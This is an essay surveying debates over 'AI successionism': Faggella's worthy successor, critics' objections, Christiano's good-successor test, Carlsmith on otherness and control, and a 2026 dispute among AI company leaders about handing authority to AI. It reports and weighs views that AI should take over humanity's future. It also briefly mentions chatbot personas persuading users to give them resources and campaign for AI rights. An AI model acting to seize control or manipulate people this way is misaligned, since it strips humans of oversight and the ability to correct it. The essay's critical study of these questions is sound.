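Faggella believes the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", a mind so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life". This wording comes from a *WIRED* report, whose opening the Center for Genetics and Society reprints. The definition makes him a control successionist, since the successor would decide what happens, including to humans.

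In a 2025 talk in San Francisco, he named two traits that the successor must have. The first is consciousness, without which nobody would enjoy the results of the successor's growth. The second is "autopoiesis", a term from biology for a system's ability to produce and maintain itself, which Faggella uses for the ability to keep evolving and generating new kinds of experience. A conscious mind that never changed might spend a billion years on the same pleasure.

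Faggella wants the successor to increase "potentia", Spinoza's Latin word for a thing's power to act. Faggella applies it to the whole range of abilities by which living things survive and develop. Humans have more of it than rodents, and he has described a future AI as being "above man as man is above rodents". Others understand the word differently. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes it as "the spark of life", though only "as far as I can tell". One of Faggella's online defenders takes it to mean life growing more complex in a way that respects human individuality. The difference matters because a successor that respected human individuality could hardly let humans die out, whereas the spark of life might flourish just as well without them.

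Vox reports that Faggella argued for succession at a second symposium, in New York. He compared consciousness, which he said may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, to a flame, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He argued that humanity may not be the best torch, and that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences and kinds of value that humans cannot imagine, people should let it.

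The torch image is a better argument for making conscious AI than for replacing anyone. Lighting a second torch does not put out the first, so the image gives no reason for humans to go extinct unless the two torches compete for fuel. Experiences also belong to someone, so when a person dies, that person's experiences stop, however many other minds there are. The image obscures this loss by suggesting that a torch can burn out without anything being lost, as long as the flame is burning somewhere else.

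A different problem with the test of worthiness is that people can come to prefer something for bad reasons. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out that some ChatGPT 4o personas have already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. A far more capable system might get people to prefer it gladly without being worthy. Faggella presumably means what people would prefer if they understood the successor and had not been manipulated. That is a better test, but people would have to apply it to a mind much cleverer than their own.

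### The danger of an unworthy one

For Faggella, a successor that felt nothing would put out the flame. The usual scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a very powerful and probably unconscious machine pursuing a badly specified goal, and such a machine would fail both of his tests. He therefore has a reason to fear AI that even someone who would not miss humanity could share. NonZero Newsletter (2026) lists "Succession scenarios to avoid" among the topics of his interview with the writer Robert Wright.

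How cautious this should make him depends on whether people can wait. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a future under a worthy successor is worth a thousand times as much as one under humans, and that a future under an unworthy successor is worth nothing. If *w* is the chance that a successor built today would be worthy, and *H* the value of the human future, then building it has an expected value of

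*w* × 1,000*H*.

If the choice is between building a successor today and never building one, building it is better whenever *w* is above one in a thousand, which would justify a reckless gamble. But if *w* is 10 per cent now and 50 years of research would raise it to 20 per cent, waiting doubles the expected value from 100*H* to 200*H*, and the lost 50 years hardly matter in a future that lasts for millions. Bostrom reasoned the same way in 2003 about settling the galaxy. On these premises, people would have reason to hurry if they thought the opportunity was about to disappear.

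Faggella leans towards caution. He told *WIRED* that his group was, if anything, in favour of slowing AI down so that it goes in the right direction. His essay *The International Governance of AI – We Unite or We Fight*, which the Lifeboat Foundation recommends, presents governments with the choice in its title. He is less definite on domestic rules. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that he wants the right amount of regulation, a position almost anyone could accept. His proposal changes the final goal of AI laboratories more than their next step. In his view, they should not aim to keep AI as an obedient tool for ever, but they have good reason not to race until they know how to make a worthy mind.

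Faggella has also given a good deal of airtime to people who want a halt. The Trajectory's series on governing advanced AI featured Connor Leahy on "Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race", Andrea Miotti on "A Human-First AI Future", and Yudkowsky. On another occasion, Yudkowsky told Faggella that he would accept a successor under conditions people do not actually face. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, had Faggella on its podcast in the episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024). The episode included the question of whether humanity should eventually create AGI at all.

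Faggella sorts opinions on AI with a three-by-three grid, which he calls the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. According to London Futurists, one axis is the kind of future people ultimately want, and the other is how they want to get there. The grid is useful because it shows that the first does not determine the second. Someone who wants AI successors can also want strict international control, and someone who wants AI to serve humans for ever can favour a race.

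### The symposia in San Francisco and New York

*WIRED* reported on the San Francisco symposium in June 2025. About 100 guests, including AI researchers, philosophers and technologists, heard three talks in a $30 million mansion. Faggella told the magazine's reporter in his invitation that the event was about the "posthuman transition", not AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

The symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with Faggella, the host, and told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella called Carson brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. In his own talk, Faggella complained about tying all moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes", and the audience applauded loudly.

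A couple of dozen people went on to a hotel balcony for drinks, where even the sympathisers wanted different things. Some were transhumanists who hoped that a version of humanity would carry on. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and then let it direct their shared evolution, although he thought that only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived, because he thought the human spirit would live on in AI systems that had learned from human writing. But a library would also outlast its readers, and nobody would call that survival. The researcher's standard is much lower than Faggella's, which requires a successor to be conscious, since a machine can learn from text without being conscious.

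Vox concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. It cites the attendance of people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. The event showed that people inside these companies can discuss the end of humanity cheerfully with others, but not how many of their colleagues agree or whether any of them has changed what a company builds. Faggella chose the guests, Carson attended without agreeing, and the reporter could name only the keynote speakers, so readers cannot tell how senior the others were. Faggella's joke to Carson implies that he thinks his view is rare outside the event.

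The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone at a big AI laboratory who saw permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI as the only option left once superintelligence exists, though he said it was not the outcome he preferred. After living in San Francisco for three weeks, Teslo had already found this way of thinking common. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI, and reports that the general public strongly opposes it. Anthropic's chief executive denies supporting it. Teslo's figure is one writer's estimate and is weaker evidence than a survey would be.

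The figure also covers something different from what Faggella proposes, because an AI that governs living humans kindly is compatible with humanity lasting forever. People who hope to merge with machines present a similar difficulty. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label leaves out people who want posthumans to take over from our species but insist on becoming those posthumans themselves. Any count of successionists depends on which of these groups it includes.

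Qureshi summarises a podcast interview in which the guest argues that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may affect decisions for a whole civilisation. If this is right, the opinions of a few hundred engineers are worth knowing even if hardly anyone else shares them. But showing that their beliefs have had this effect would take evidence about their decisions, not just about what they say at parties.

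### Plastic trees and better forests

In a 2026 online essay, a critic of successionism tells a story about a walker in a forest who meets a "Forest Successionist". The Forest Successionist says that plastic plants and drones could make a greener forest with more birdsong. The walker prefers real plants because they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and give insects somewhere to live. The Forest Successionist replies that sufficiently advanced plastic could do all that too, only more so, and calls the walker a backward hominid who would deprive future generations of "infinitely plantier plants".

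The critic argues that people cannot list everything that makes a forest good, let alone everything that makes love or meaning good. A machine that increases whatever is on the list may destroy something nobody thought to include. Even if people kept choosing the new version once they had it, that would not be a reason to adopt it, because someone forced to take fentanyl might also keep choosing fentanyl.

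Two commenters defended the idea of improving on a forest. One called the Forest Successionist "clearly correct". The other agreed that a plastic forest would be worse, but complained that the critic had not tried to imagine a better one. It might have trees the size of coastal redwoods with natural handholds for climbing, peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, no ticks or mosquitoes, and wolves and bears that never attack people. The commenter added that the forests Americans walk in today are themselves poor replacements. Loggers have cut down 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods, and an invasive fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. Anyone who regrets those changes already accepts that a forest can be better or worse than the existing one.

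This is a good answer to anyone who thinks forests should stay exactly as they are. It resembles Feenberg's complaint about Heidegger's examples, because the critic compares the real forest at its best with an artificial one at its worst. But the commenter would not replace every forest, because variety has value too, whereas full successionism replaces all of humanity.

The comparison with forests also leaves out a more important difference. People who replace a forest are still there to judge the new one, but when AI replaces people, those who were to judge the improvement are gone. Trees also do not mind being replaced, as far as anyone knows. A forester who fells an old oak to plant a better one has not wronged the oak, whereas a person has plans, and a claim not to be killed that holds even if something better could take their place.

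### What happens at the maximum

The critic separately objects to people who name one fundamental source of value, such as complexity. A machine that maximised complexity by the usual exact measure would fill the universe with random noise. That measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given text. A million zeros have very little of it, because a one-line program can print them. A play has more, but English is repetitive enough that the program can be shorter than the play. Random noise has the most, because the program has to contain the whole text. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs more than 20 digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by that much.

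Maximizing entropy is no better, because entropy is highest when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas. Negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of its maximum entropy, is highest when everything is motionless at absolute zero. The critic argues that "intelligence" seems to escape this problem only because nobody can define it mathematically, and that if someone did, its maximum would probably look just as silly. The critic accuses Faggella of avoiding the problem by inventing a new word, "potentia".

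The examples show that neither complexity nor entropy can be the only thing that matters. The claim about intelligence is a guess, though a reasonable one. The objection is to maximising one quantity, whoever does it. A human government that maximised national income and cared about nothing else would also do terrible things, and a universe packed with identical blissful humans would strike most people as a waste. So the argument is a reason to prefer minds that care about many things, whether those minds are human or machine.

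Faggella's defenders can say that a worthy successor would be such a mind. One commenter gave the deliberately mad example of replacing everyone with copies of the chatbot Claude 3 Opus, which would be succession without maximising anything. In the commenter's more serious case, someone 50 years from now might find an AI more compassionate, intelligent and poetic than himself, and choose to let it continue as his descendant instead of having children. He would be relying on ordinary judgements of character, not a formula. The Trajectory also devoted an episode to a thinker known as Weaver, who wants intelligence to expand the range of possible goals and values instead of optimising for goals set in advance.

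The reply answers the objection as the critic states it, but it leaves Faggella with a choice. If potentia is definite enough to rank possible successors, people can ask what a universe that maximized it would be like. If it isn't, they can't use it to tell a worthy successor from the unworthy kind he fears. He could avoid the choice by listing several goods and allowing none of them to crowd out the rest. He would then be quite close to Yudkowsky, and would have to argue for which goods belong on the list.

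The critic suspects that potentia already leaves something out. In *Muses, not Sirens*, an essay on AI partners, Faggella recommends virtual lovers that give men "fuel to focus more and work harder". The critic objects that this omits love for another person. Faggella's larger view could be right even if he is wrong about romance, but the example illustrates how a theory that values abilities may end up valuing people for their output.

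### What should govern the future

Another commenter thought the critic had misread Faggella by treating the choice as one between humans and AIs. On this reading, *The Trajectory* questions the assumption that humans must be in charge without assuming that AIs will replace them. The commenter saw the real issue as what kind of process should govern the future, such as how decentralised and open to new ideas it should be. They wanted a long period of reflection before anyone settled the matter, and warned that banning the question would damage the habit of inquiry on which liberal democracy depends. They added that keeping humans in control might cause enormous suffering to AI systems.

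The commenter's interpretation is more attractive than Faggella's definition as a description of what people ought to discuss. But it is generous to Faggella, as the commenter partly acknowledged by declining to speak for him. In Faggella's definition, the successor, "not humanity", determines the future, and The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach* presents the interviews as a search for posthuman minds that "deserve to steer the future". A process that keeps options open would also have to include people who can still say no, so humans would need to remain in control, at least during the long reflection.

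The critic would rather people not feel that they must justify themselves at all, and proposes "a certain territoriality", by which people may protect themselves and their descendants and keep their own goals, even if someone proves that something else would be better. But others can claim the same permission, as the commenter with the better forest pointed out. The founders of an AI company could ignore every argument against building superintelligence because building it is *their* goal, and an AI could claim the galaxy on the same grounds. The critic could sensibly answer that defending one's own home is different from taking over everyone else's, but that distinction is a moral principle that applies to everybody, so it needs the kind of justification that territoriality was supposed to make unnecessary. The commenter also doubted that it would be enough, since humans could lose power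 gradually without anyone violating their property rights.

Argument may not be able to resolve some of this disagreement. The commenter who called the Forest Successionist "clearly correct" felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of posthuman AIs, and did not expect those humans to be any closer to his present values than the AIs. Asked whether he would toss a coin to choose between having a baby and having a robot, he said he was not planning to have children, and that present robots were not conscious or generally better than babies. He wanted to go on living himself but did not care about his line of descent. The critic's appeal to "you and your lineage" has no force for such a person, though he still has an excellent reason to oppose any successor that would kill him.

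### Why people might want to believe it

Jan Kulveit examines why successionism spreads, and addresses whether it is true only in an appendix. He thinks ideas often catch on because they remove a conflict between things people already believe. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that humans would probably lose control of minds much more powerful than their own. They build it anyway, and they want to think of themselves as good. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir removes this conflict and lets them see themselves as heroes. Successionism can also ease grief at becoming obsolete and dread of extinction. It appeals to people who want to be on the winning side, and it lets people keep believing that technological progress makes life better.

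Kulveit mentions other beliefs that would relieve the builder just as well, such as that the risk is low or that it is better for "the good guys" to build AGI first. He considers these more popular than successionism. His account therefore does more to explain why a builder might want a comforting belief than why a few choose successionism. It also fits Faggella rather poorly, because he does market research and does not build AI, and someone looking for comfort would be unlikely to choose a theory on which a mistake could ruin the whole future of life.

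Kulveit predicts that the tension will be strongest among people socially close to the development of AGI, and will grow as AGI gets nearer. If Williams is right that handing control to AI is popular around the San Francisco laboratories and very unpopular elsewhere, that roughly fits this prediction. But the pattern might also exist because people who already believed in AI successors moved to San Francisco to build them. A survey that followed engineers from before they joined a laboratory could distinguish the two explanations.

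Even a successful prediction would not show that successionism is false, just as Watson-Watt's remark about printed paper did not show that Ellul was wrong. As with the nostalgia charge, the motive matters most when nobody can check the claim, and nobody can yet check whether a machine is conscious. That is a reason to ask successionists for better arguments, but it does not justify ignoring the ones they have given.

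One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Fear of catastrophe can also make people feel important and part of a group. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of doom, and that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. He was defending his choice of example, but his remark is also a good reason for caution, because a method that weakens true and false beliefs alike cannot distinguish between them.

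The appendix contains the kind of arguments the reader had asked for. Kulveit writes that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before deciding on anything irreversible. He argues that succession in practice would require force or trickery, because most people want their children to inherit the future. He also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then treating it as support for the forms that will probably happen if nobody prevents them. Faggella could accept this distinction, since his fear of an unworthy successor depends on it.

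## Christiano, Carlsmith and others: accepting AI successors on conditions

Faggella starts from the hope of a worthy successor and worries about getting the wrong one. Paul Christiano started from the possibility that alignment would fail. In 2018, while working on alignment at OpenAI, he asked in the essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* how much people would lose if the AI they built used the universe for its own purposes. He guessed that the AI's own flourishing would make up for about a quarter of the loss, but said that more thinking could move this figure down to zero or above 90 per cent.

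### What counts as a good successor

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If a future under aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9,

so a good successor has to be at least nine-tenths as good as an aligned AI. On his own guess, the average unaligned AI scores about 0.25 and fails badly. But that average could mean that every unaligned AI is mediocre, or that a quarter of them are as good as an aligned one and the rest are worthless. If the truth is closer to the latter, it would be extremely useful to know which are which. Christiano suspected that there are many good successors, and he considered finding out which AIs they are probably the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

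The definition mostly concerns what an AI would do with other stars and galaxies, so an AI could meet it and still kill everyone on Earth. One reader also questioned assigning zero to extinction, arguing that if other intelligent life could arise in the regions an AI would reach, a worthless AI that expands forever is much worse than a nuclear war that kills only humans.

The more valuable a future under unaligned AI would be, the less alignment matters. If that future is worth *v* and an aligned one is worth 1, then raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point gains 0.01 × (1 − *v*). Compared with the gain when *v* is zero, the gain is three-quarters as large when *v* is 0.25 and a tenth as large when *v* is 0.9. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 reply to Christiano, argues that people who put *v* near zero often have a stereotype in mind, usually the paperclip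 maximiser. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from the writer's own Twitter poll, and people with a crude picture of unaligned AI could still be right about *v*. The formula also leaves out the interests of people now alive, who have good reason to want alignment if an unaligned AI might kill them.

Christiano still prefers aligned AI to an unaligned AI that is probably a good successor. An aligned AI lets people keep thinking about what they want before they do anything irreversible, whereas an unaligned one ends that deliberation. He offers the good successor as a plan B in case alignment proves very hard. If alignment has a chance *q* of success and failure is worth nothing, plan B is better whenever *v* exceeds *q*. Yudkowsky estimates a 99.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which makes *q* half a per cent, so almost any successor with some value would be the better choice.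 But he also thinks that nearly all possible minds want things humans would find worthless, which would make a good successor about as hard to build as an aligned AI. A reader of Christiano's essay objected similarly that a good successor would have to come from a process that roughly copies human values, such as an attempt at alignment that nearly worked. Christiano regards plan B as a separate problem that might be easier or harder than alignment, and notes that people had put very little effort into finding out which.

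### Caring about an AI and handing it the future

Christiano distinguishes between an AI having preferences that are good to satisfy, so that the universe goes well if it gets its way, and an AI being a moral patient, meaning a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* compares AI with animals, which many people think deserve moral consideration because they can suffer or have rich mental lives. Someone can campaign against factory farms for this reason without wanting cows to govern. A machine that felt nothing, and so wasn't a moral patient, might still have excellent preferences if it would fill the galaxy with happy creatures.

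Christiano worries that compassionate people will confuse concern for the welfare of AIs with the view that people should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do, and will argue for that view without meaning to. Page accusing Musk of speciesism is a good example.

According to Christiano, many people compare AIs to the children they raise, and so feel that they should be happy for their AI descendants, whatever those descendants choose to do. An optimist imagines our automated children spreading through the universe and making some strange kind of art. Christiano thinks it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some strange kind of profit. He doesn't think either comparison is accurate. But people build both companies and AI to do useful work, so the PepsiCo comparison is at least a reason not to rely on the word "children".

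Christiano also expected companies to be able to train AIs to evoke sympathy. He describes a world in which the PepsiCo-like AI is much better than humans at seeming human, so anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster. He acknowledges the opposite danger, that people will mistreat AIs that deserve sympathy, since humans have often been terrible to creatures that deserved it. To address both dangers, he proposes finding out what a given AI is actually like and treating it kindly in the meantime in case it can suffer.

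### Changing places with another civilisation

Christiano argues, starting from the golden rule, that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He would feel uncomfortable if the people of Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri, for much the same reasons he would object to one country cheating another. If alignment is hard, an unaligned AI might be in the same position as those aliens. Humans got here first and can prevent it from existing, but only by risking extinction or an AI that nobody would be happy with.

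To make this more exact he describes a scheme that he calls implausible and "completely insane":

1. People simulate a planet like Earth and let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours.
2. They test whether the simulated civilisation is nice, which here means willing to make the same offer to someone else instead of risking extinction.
3. If it passes, they show it the real world and hand over control.

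If every civilisation did this, each would give up its planet and receive another inside somebody else's simulation, and none would have to take a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The test stops selfish civilisations from keeping their own planets while also receiving one from a generous civilisation, so the generous exchange planets only with one another. If just one civilisation in ten passes, people have to run about ten simulations, which takes more resources, but the scheme still works.

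Nobody is going to build AI this way, so the scheme is useful mainly as a test of principle. Someone who would accept the exchange agrees that beings with no human ancestors could deserve the future, and that the size of their planets or the laws of physics they evolved under make little difference. That is enough to refute the view that only humans or perfectly obedient machines are acceptable successors. It doesn't show much about the AI systems companies make, because these are trained on human text and then on tasks, and none has had to live with others of its kind in the way that makes an evolved civilisation recognisable.

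A reader objected that if people would hand the universe to a simulated civilisation only because they expect it to be decent by human standards, then the answer to Christiano's question is that unaligned AI is valuable when it is in fact aligned. The disagreement is partly about the word "aligned". Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it buys apples when the operator would have preferred oranges. A good successor isn't trying to do what anyone on Earth wants, so it is unaligned in his sense, however admirable. But the reader is right that the standard comes from human judgement, which matters for the humanism charge. Using that standard doesn't rank humans above what they make. It also doesn't assume a fixed human essence, since Christiano expects people to revise their views about what makes life worth living. Anyone who judges successors,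 including Faggella, has to judge them by his own values.

### Carlsmith on mistrust and control

In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined where the wish to judge and steer other minds comes from. The series is about how agents with different values should treat one another and the ethics of seeking and sharing power. It opens with what he considers the shortest argument for AI risk, which is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He admits that the logic is far from airtight.

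In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith reconstructed the outlook behind Yudkowsky's longer argument, which Carlsmith calls "deep atheism". It holds that nature is indifferent, with no God or goodness underneath it, and that intelligent beings do not come to share the same values as they get smarter. On this view, advanced aliens would probably agree with us about mathematics, because both would be responding to the same structure. But an agent that cares only about paperclips would use its growing intelligence to ask which bent pieces of metal count as paperclips, much as humans reflect on whether distant people matter as much as near ones.

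Someone who believes this can't trust nature, reason in other minds, or competition. E/acc does trust competition, but competition rewards power, so whoever sacrifices some goodness for more power is more likely to win. Most ways of arranging matter are neither good nor bad, so if nobody steers, the likely result is something pointless. The remaining option is to take control oneself. Carlsmith uses the Chinese terms yin, for letting go, and yang, for active control, and suggests that deep atheism pushes people strongly towards yang. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, he observes that on Yudkowsky's account humans and AIs share this ambition. The AI sees that the universe won't pursue its goals for it, so it seeks power, as do the people who fear it.

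Carlsmith then applies Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile to differences between humans, which its supporters seldom do. Yudkowsky holds that a slightly wrong goal becomes disastrous when something very powerful pursues it to the limit. A libertarian and a utilitarian might agree about many policies today, but if each could rearrange every atom in the universe, the results might have little in common. The same could be true of two friends. If small differences in values are that dangerous, a superintelligent version of your mother is a threat to you for the same reason that an AI is, and "team humanity" has no common values to defend. Carlsmith doesn't claim that value is this fragile, and says there is much to debate.

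He finds a tension between the idea that an AI might be a stranger who deserves gentleness and the argument for fearing it, which implies that any stranger with different values is a rival for the universe. Alignment also goes further than restraint, because it aims to decide in advance what another mind will want. Most people would find it monstrous to do that to an adult, although parents try a milder version with their children.

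Christiano's distinction removes some of the difficulty, because people can be kind to a mind without giving it power. But a mind without power depends on the kindness of those who have power, and humans' treatment of animals is a reason to worry. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, list ten challenges for anyone who wants to avoid both unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AIs that merit moral consideration. The measures that make an AI safe, such as watching it constantly and rewriting it when it misbehaves, might be wrong to use on a person.

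Carlsmith later discussed successors with Faggella in The Trajectory's episode *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. According to the episode notes, he thinks of a worthy successor as a civilisation that has grown wiser, with AI as a set of tools that help people think more clearly and do better philosophy. On this view nobody is replaced, so it is barely successionism. It suits people who share Christiano's wish to reflect before deciding. But it relies on the AIs being tools, and if they turn out to be minds with interests of their own, the question of how to treat them returns. People would also need a way to tell whether an AI was making them wiser or just persuading them, since both would feel like learning.

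### Successors as insurance

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose creating artificial successors as a kind of insurance against the tragedy of human extinction. A published commentary on their article raises the concern that planning for successors might mean accepting extinction as inevitable too quickly, when people should concentrate on avoiding it. It also says the value of the successors' future would be unclear if they had no phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it is like to be them.

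A simple model shows how the two concerns combine. Let *p* be the chance that humans go extinct without the scheme, *e* the amount by which the scheme raises that chance (through neglect, or because the successors are themselves dangerous), and *v* the value of the successors' future as a share of a human one. The scheme raises the expected value of the future if

(*p* + *e*) × *v* > *e*, which is the same as *v* > *e* / (*p* + *e*).

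If *p* is 10 per cent and the scheme adds one percentage point to it, the successors need only be worth about a tenth as much as humanity. If it adds ten points, they need to be worth half as much. If they are worth nothing, no added risk is justified. Unconscious machines might still have some value as caretakers, for example if they could one day bring humans back from stored cells, but they would then be insurance for humanity rather than its successors.

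Insurance also normally pays someone who suffered the loss or cared about the person insured. Human extinction would leave no such person, so the scheme makes sense only to people who think, as Bostrom did in 2003, that good lives count whoever has them. It is still a more modest proposal than Faggella's, because someone can prepare for human extinction without hoping for it. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that a worthy AI successor would be worth attempting if human extinction were nearly certain, and objects only to people who would choose one because it is better. That objection relies on partiality towards one's own descendants, which itself needs defending.

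### Who should make the decisions

In November 2026 a dispute about handing decisions to AI reached the heads of the largest AI companies. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees agreed among themselves that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters argue that once an AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to give it authority becomes irrational, just as people should drive less once self-driving cars are clearly safer. Mills cites unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders can't tell how many employees hold this view. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued publicly for human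 control, and that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), in Newsweek, reports that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and compared government by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

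The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's chief did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction fits some of them well. In February he had said that people should turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which could easily mean cars. The distinction fits less well with a 2024 essay in which he imagined, as one possible future, AI systems distributing resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He added, though, that the AIs might derive their criteria from human values.

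In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. A passenger who tells a self-driving car where to go no longer steers but still chooses the destination. That supports Amodei's distinction for any single task. The distinction weakens as people hand over more tasks, because setting goals includes changing them when things go wrong, and people can't do that if they no longer understand what is happening. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and gives reasons that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse and permanently give up everything that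 only such an AI could do. One approval does little harm, but after many thousands, people might be only nominally in charge. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took a firmer line in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its own future, and proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Christiano had written that putting a competent aligned AI in charge gives up no control, since it goes on doing what people want. By Chin and colleagues' definition, such an AI would certainly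 help people achieve their goals. Whether people still set those goals would depend on whether they could understand the choices well enough to change their minds.

Altman and Brockman run a competitor of Anthropic, and the same post calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that a few days earlier Amodei had accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Adopting a shared limit would count as doing something different, but so far the limit is only a proposal.

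People can accept a handover to AI without being control successionists, who think that AI *should* rule. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take over the running of society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he explains that people share it because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. The laboratory employee who spoke to Teslo thought only that an AI ruler would be much better than everyone dying.

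Whether people should stay in charge is a separate question from whether AIs have experiences. A machine that feels nothing could govern humans well, and all the happiness under its rule would be human. An experiential successionist can therefore agree with Altman that people should stay in charge, and Christiano comes close to holding both views. He thinks people on both sides can want a universe eventually filled with morally valuable AI, and he wants humans to keep the ability to decide which kind. Forethought, a research organisation, has asked whether people should also hand over the important moral decisions, and to what kinds of AI. That question is harder for this position because choosing a successor is one of those decisions.

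### Judging an unfamiliar mind

Christiano and Carlsmith avoid species chauvinism, and they have a better reason than Page or Verdon to care what replaces humanity. But their position requires them to say which minds are valuable, and there is no agreed way to find out. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) describes how far apart philosophers are on AI consciousness alone. They disagree about whether consciousness consists in what a system does or in something further, and about whether computation is enough for it or living tissue is needed. Even those who think function is what counts disagree about how closely an AI's workings must resemble a brain's. No outside observer can check whether an AI is conscious, because people can directly observe only their own consciousness.

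Settling all of that would still leave Christiano's other question of what the AI would do with the universe if it controlled it. People can ask it, but an AI trained to be likeable will give likeable answers. They can also watch how it behaves while humans are in charge, but they need to know how it would behave when humans aren't. In a later online discussion of the same issue, one participant estimated that a future under unaligned AI would have 10 to 30 per cent of the value of a future under aligned AI. Another estimated 15 per cent if people built the AI tomorrow and 25 per cent if they built it in a century. Both described their numbers as rough, and neither based them on measurements.

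Some warnings about AI don't depend on such numbers. Carlsmith reminded his Stanford audience that people with almost any philosophy object to AI systems killing them, and the eight billion people now alive can object without deciding whether a machine is conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both make the larger claim that an AI takeover would also destroy nearly all the value of the future, and that claim does depend on the numbers. Someone who puts *v* at 0.9 can reject it while agreeing with every technical prediction about how AI might escape control.

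Uncertainty about *v* favours Christiano's advice to keep the choice open, since people can later reverse a mistaken refusal to hand over the future, but not a mistaken handover. But if Bostrom is right about ageing, many people will die during the wait. And if some AIs are already moral patients, people will be keeping them under control, and perhaps mistreating them, until the question of their value is settled.

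## Gebru and Torres: eugenics, religion and two meanings of human extinction

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think it is already a mistake to ask, as Christiano and Carlsmith do, what an AI would have to be like to deserve the future. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems and founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction who belonged for years to the movement that both now attack. They argue that transhumanist hopes make a warning about AI less trustworthy, because someone who hopes for posthumans may not mind the end of our own species, and because the hope itself comes from eugenics. On this view, people like Yudkowsky avoid idealising humanity only because they are ready to discard it.

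### The seven movements

The acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space. Gebru and Torres were writing a paper about the beliefs behind the race to build AGI, and they kept having to list the same people's affiliations, as they recall in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Bostrom was typical. He was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the Singularity, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. The letters stand for:

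- Transhumanism, which Torres calls the "backbone" of the bundle.
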